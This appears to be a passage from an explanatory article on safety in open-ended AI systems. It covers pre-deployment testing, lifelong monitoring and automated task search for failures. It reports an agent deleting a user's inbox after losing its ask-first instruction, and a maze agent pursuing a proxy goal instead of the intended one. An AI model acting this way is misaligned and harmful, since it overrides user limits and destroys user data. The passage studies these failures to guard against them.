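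The correction requires a simulator that can return to an exact state, and knowledge of how often the hidden condition really occurs. The experiment had both, including exact probabilities for the ice. If the estimated frequency were wrong, the method would train the agent for that wrong frequency.

### Safety before deployment

These problems are harder to check for in advance in open-ended systems. Sheth and colleagues argue that safety work must therefore come before deployment. A safety test covers what the system does now, but what the system produces later will be harder to predict and may exceed the same risk limit. The agent and its environment also change together, so rules that worked earlier may stop working.

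Their practical example is an agent built with the OpenClaw software, which was instructed to ask before acting on a user's emails. It lost that instruction when it compressed its working memory, and began deleting the inbox. The agent was not open-ended in the formal sense, but the incident shows how a long-running system can lose a constraint it started with.

Unpredictable products can be harmless, as in an endless series of surprising mazes. Sheth and colleagues accept looser limits where little is at stake, as in games and art. Because an open-ended system's products must also be learnable, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. The argument therefore supports monitoring throughout a system's life more strongly than a single, stricter test before release. Their proposals include such monitoring, along with limits on how much each new product may differ from the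 last.

Automatic task search can expose failures early. The regret-based teachers found mazes in which the mouse ignored the cheese, although they had no information about the proxy goal it pursued instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding such tasks too, which would let the testing improve along with the agents. Sheth and colleagues call robustness testing an important beneficial use of open-ended methods and recommend using them to look for failures in other AI systems. But they warn that the same search can produce new failures as a system moves beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it. A search can also find only the failures that its task space contains and its reward can detect, so people still have to decide which harms it should look for.
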